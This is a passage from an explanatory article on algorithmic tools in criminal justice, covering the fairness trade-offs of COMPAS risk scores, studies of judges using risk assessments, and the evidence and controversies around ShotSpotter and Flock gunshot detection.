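| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Others labeled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 350 of 500 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

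A judge can trust a high score equally in both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get one in Group A as in the other group. This can happen even if the tool treats people of different races the same way. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members get high scores, and the mistaken high scores are spread over fewer people who don't reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the conflict is general. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, then:

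false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × share of reoffenders caught

For Group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or 30 percent. For Group B, the first term is 0.25 instead of 1, so the rate is 7.5 percent. To lower Group A's rate to 7.5 percent without changing the predictive value, the tool would have to catch only 17.5 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 70 percent. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

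The unequal errors therefore don't prove that Northpointe built a faulty formula, though they matter to a person who loses their freedom because of an error. As with bail scores, both measures depend on police records, which here include charges as minor as driving with an expired license. If police stop Black drivers more often, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and equal predictive value is much less reassuring.

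### Are judges any better?

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with bail judges in New York City. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges release many more people than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

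In the final version, published in 2018, their simulation cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people without more missed dates. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. One problem was that judges reacted to "noise," or details unrelated to risk. The study is the best evidence against assuming that people would be fairer than software. However, the researchers built their own algorithm rather than testing COMPAS, and they ran it in a simulation where judges couldn't overrule it.

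Risk scores can influence the sentences judges give. Angwin and colleagues describe Paul Zilly, whom a Wisconsin court convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, said they were about as bad as they could be, and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the score.

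Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing across Virginia, which shows what judges usually do better than a single case can. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They also systematically departed from the recommendations, especially by being more lenient with young defendants, whom the formula rated as risky. The study found no detectable improvement in public safety and no overall drop in the number of people jailed. The judges weren't necessarily making mistakes, since many people think a 19-year-old deserves some leniency, and a score that measures only risk doesn't account for that.

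A tool can also change decisions without giving a judge new information. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that judges may learn that releasing someone was a mistake, but never learn whether a defendant they jailed could have been safely released. That gives them a reason to be harsh. The economist Alex Albright has found that a recommendation to release makes judges more lenient in borderline cases, probably because they can share the blame if something goes wrong. This is the smokescreen that the *Coded Bias* reviewer complained of, and here it got some defendants out of jail.

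### What is still in use

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it hadn't bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Andrew Ferguson predicted in 2021 that large vendors would keep selling crime forecasts under other names, which would make them harder for outsiders to study. American police can still buy these forecasts because the United States has no national ban, although some cities have banned predictive policing, including Santa Cruz, California, in 2020. Courts in many states still use risk scores.

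The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary place-based forecasts, so PredPol's maps would probably have been legal.

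Britain is outside the EU, and its police use both place-based and person-based crime prediction tools. *Automated Racism*, a February 2025 Amnesty International report, found that at least 33 UK police forces had used such tools, of which 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones. Amnesty argued that the tools repeat the racial bias in stop-and-search and other police records, and called for a ban. Its count shows how common the tools are, but doesn't measure their effect on crime or arrests.

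Crime forecasts can guide responses other than police patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts compared crime data with land use and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organization used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces.

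## What did Motherboard report about gunshot detection, and what has happened since?

Todd Feathers wrote Motherboard's main investigations of gunshot detection, published in July 2021. He reported that Chicago had put ShotSpotter microphones almost entirely in Black and Latino neighborhoods, that most alerts led police to no evidence of a crime, and that company analysts sometimes changed alerts when police asked. Vice later corrected one of the most damaging details. Official reviews in Chicago and New York also found that police seldom confirm alerts, though nobody knows how many unconfirmed alerts are false alarms. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. Rose doesn't seem to have written or said anything publicly about gunshot detection.

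### How an alert becomes a police visit

After ShotSpotter's software locates and classifies a sound, a human reviewer listens to it and can overrule the classification. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the alert then went to an analyst in a police district, who contacted the city's dispatch office. Dispatchers gave the alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

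In June 2023, New York police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Dispatchers took another 50 seconds, and the first officers arrived three minutes after that. The officers may know how many shots the microphones picked up, but they usually know nothing about the people they will meet.

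### What the analysts changed

Chicago police charged Michael Williams with murdering Safarain Herring in May 2020. Williams said Herring was hit in a drive-by shooting. ShotSpotter's software had classified the sound as a firework, and a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. The original version of Vice's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* reported that another analyst later moved the coordinates about a mile, to near where a camera had filmed Williams's car.

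That was wrong. The first alert had the coordinates of the right intersection, but it also gave the street address of a park entrance a mile away, and the company later changed the address. The reviewer had reclassified the sound within a minute, according to SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022), so the reclassification was a normal part of the process. Prosecutors still withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence when Williams's lawyer asked the court to examine whether the method was scientifically valid, and they later dropped the case.

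The story of Silvon Simmons holds up better. Police in Rochester, New York, stopped the wrong car in 2016, shot Simmons in the back, and charged him with firing first. ShotSpotter's software had classified the sounds as a helicopter. After police contacted the company, an analyst found four gunshots, the same number that police had fired. Police asked for another search, and Paul Greene, the company's expert witness, found a fifth. No physical evidence showed that Simmons had fired. The jury heard an edited copy of the recording because the company had deleted the original. The jury acquitted him of attempted murder, and a judge overturned his conviction for possessing a gun, citing ShotSpotter's unreliability.

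Greene also found five extra shots in the Chicago case of Ernesto Godinez, who was convicted of shooting a federal agent. Police had recovered shell casings near the doorway where video showed Godinez standing, but they couldn't match the casings to the bullets that hit the agent. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2021.

Greene testified in the Simmons case that changing a classification on a customer's instruction "happens all the time," though he said the company had refused some requests. ShotSpotter told Motherboard that its reviewers agree with the software more than 90 percent of the time and that police rarely ask it to recheck a location. A second search can find real shots that the software missed. But police who ask for one often already have a theory, and an analyst who knows the theory may interpret the recording to fit it. It would be safer to give the recording to someone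 who doesn't know what the police hope to find.

ShotSpotter sued Vice for about $300 million in October 2021. The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the case in June 2022, before trial. The judge found that Greene's testimony showed "a pattern of alterations," and that the other disputed statements were substantially true, opinion, or not defamatory for other reasons. He also found too little evidence that Vice had knowingly or recklessly published falsehoods. The dismissal did not establish that all of the reporting was accurate, and Vice later added a correction about the Williams case. ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, described the correction as a retraction of the core allegations. It removed the claim about moving a gunshot by a mile but kept the claims about extra shots in the other two cases.

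### How often police find evidence

The argument about false alarms depends mostly on what officers recorded after an alert. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group that backed Williams's request for a hearing, analyzed Chicago dispatch records. *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* summarizes the analysis, which found that 89 percent of alerts led police to no gun crime and 86 percent to no crime at all. The Inspector General and the New York comptroller later did similar counts.

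| Review | Period | What counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Justice Center | July 2019 to April 2021 | Police recorded a gun crime | 11% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020 to May 2021 | Police recorded a likely gun crime | 9.1% |
| New York City Comptroller | Eight months in 2022 and 2023 | Police confirmed a shooting | 8% to 20%, depending on the month |

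The two Chicago figures come from the same records for largely the same months, so neither independently confirms the other. The Inspector General's figure covers all 50,176 alerts, including 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Without those, the share is 10.9 percent. New York's definition was broader, since police there could confirm a shooting from a witness, a video or a 911 call, but its share was still low.

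Police may find no evidence of a shooting even when an alert is correct. Someone may fire into the air and leave, a revolver doesn't eject its casings, and witnesses may not want to talk. Of New York's 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings and decided that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers. They couldn't tell what had caused the other 771, so the false alarm rate could have been anywhere from 5 to 87 percent.

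SoundThinking advertises 97 percent accuracy. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, which SoundThinking paid for, supported that number using errors customers reported. Edgeworth found that the result didn't seem to depend on how readily customers reported errors. But officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, so they have no error to report.

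A fair test would involve setting off guns and fireworks at known times and places and counting how many of each produced alerts. Motherboard reported in 2021 that the company hadn't allowed independent testing of its algorithms, and *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) still called the technology untested.

New York's contract made the problem worse by scoring the company only on the shootings it missed:

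score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, which gave it a score of 78 percent. If it had also sent police to 100 firecrackers, its score would have risen to 87 percent. The police department objected to judging the system by confirmed shootings, because detectives may confirm a shooting later, but it didn't track how often they did.

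### Does it help?

The best argument for gunshot detection is that it alerts police to some shootings that nobody reports. There was no 911 call for 33 of the 122 shootings that New York police confirmed in June 2023. Supporters often give much higher figures for unreported gunfire. A 2016 Brookings study found that only about 12 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington led to a 911 call. But it used ShotSpotter data to measure the gunfire, so any false alarms would make residents seem less likely to call than they are.

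Police also arrive faster after an alert. In New York they took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The department argues that the advantage is larger than this because people hesitate before calling. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a critic of the system, cites a 2019 medical study by Anna Goldenberg and colleagues that found shorter prehospital times for gunshot patients. According to Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), researchers at Northeastern University found that ShotSpotter improved response times and helped police locate victims and recover evidence, but they didn't find the promised reduction in gun violence.

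A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found that gunshot detection had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. ShotSpotter pointed Motherboard to a New York University study in which assaults fell by 30 percent in some parts of St. Louis County. However, ShotSpotter had given the research group unrestricted funding, and the company's chief executive sat on the group's advisory board.

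Sending police to thousands of alerts can also delay help for other people. Tech Policy Press describes research by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that ShotSpotter's introduction in Chicago delayed police dispatches by about a minute and arrivals by nearly two. This is compatible with the New York figures, because officers can reach a suspected shooting sooner while people calling about other emergencies wait longer.

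### Where unequal treatment comes in

Errors in classifying sounds are one possible source of bias. Nobody seems to have shown that the software mistakes more fireworks for gunfire in Black neighborhoods than it would in white ones, but its performance does vary by place. ShotSpotter missed its Manhattan target in 30 of 41 months, which it blamed partly on noise and dense buildings in Harlem. Those errors were undetected shootings, which deprived residents of a quick response rather than bringing them extra police.

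The placement of sensors determines which neighborhoods get the false alarms. Chicago covered 12 police districts, which were the ones with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents, according to the MacArthur Justice Center's *The Burden on Communities of Color*. Motherboard pointed out that mainly white areas in the north and northwest had no sensors even though gun crime occurred throughout the city. But gun crime could still be much more common in some areas than others. The company says that cities can't afford full coverage and that police choose the areas with the most gun violence.

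New York's auditors mostly confirmed that explanation for their city. The first sensors went to Brooklyn and the Bronx, which had the most shootings. However, the police covered five precincts that each had 21 to 37 shootings in 2014 but left out five others that had 38 to 59. They added the missing precincts between 2016 and 2018.

The last source is how officers act. Chicago's Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to street stops, and police recovered a gun in only 152 of those cases. The office also read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or to explain what they did during it. Only one of the ten led to an arrest. In one case, a man crossing the street gave officers the middle finger, and they noticed something heavy in his hoodie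 pocket. They cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to suspect a gun, patted him down, and found no weapon.

Ten reports are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how an alert can affect people who had nothing to do with it. Frequent alerts can make a whole neighborhood look suspicious, as old arrests can in a crime forecast. A false alarm then does harm by sending armed officers to the scene and later by helping to justify a search.

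If technology serves those who already have power, as Rose argues, we would expect gunshot detection to be placed and used unequally. Her argument does little to explain poor sound recognition, which could happen in a police department with no prejudice. Placement is weak evidence for her view, since a department that only wanted to reach victims would also put microphones where most shootings happen. The stop reports are better evidence, because officers used a system for locating gunfire as a reason to search people they hadn't connected to any shot.

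### Chicago, New York and Flock

Chicago's gunshot alerts stopped on September 23, 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson declined to renew the contract and fought with City Council members for months. Supporters said the system could save lives, but Type Investigations (2024) reported that it routinely missed shootings in the areas it covered.

UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* examined what changed after the shutdown by comparing the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Police response times improved by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes in areas that never had them. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the May 2026 analysis had no peer review or written methodology and didn't account for seasons. Comparing the same months does account for seasons, but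 the areas also differed in other ways, so the shutdown may not explain all of the difference in improvement.

In 2024, the New York City comptroller's office recommended that police evaluate ShotSpotter more thoroughly before renewing its contract. The police department refused, saying that losing the service could endanger the public. Comptroller Brad Lander later declined to register a contract extension, saying it broke the city's purchasing rules, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. SoundThinking says that more than 170 cities worldwide use ShotSpotter.

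Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read license plates, sells a rival system called Audio Detection. Quintrell (2026) explains in *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most* that each device analyzes sound in windows of about five seconds and, apart from scheduled diagnostic samples, saves only clips that seem to contain an event such as a gunshot or car crash. Police can then see which vehicles Flock's cameras recorded nearby.

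Flock had also tested a feature to detect human distress, including screaming. In October 2025, the EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the feature could send armed police to any loud argument and would break eavesdropping laws in several states. Flock announced on July 10, 2026, that it had removed the feature, which it said only a few customers had tried. The EFF credited public pressure and called the original plan an example of companies finding new uses for surveillance equipment after cities have installed it. Flock still uses its microphones to detect fireworks and sideshows, street gatherings where drivers perform stunts.
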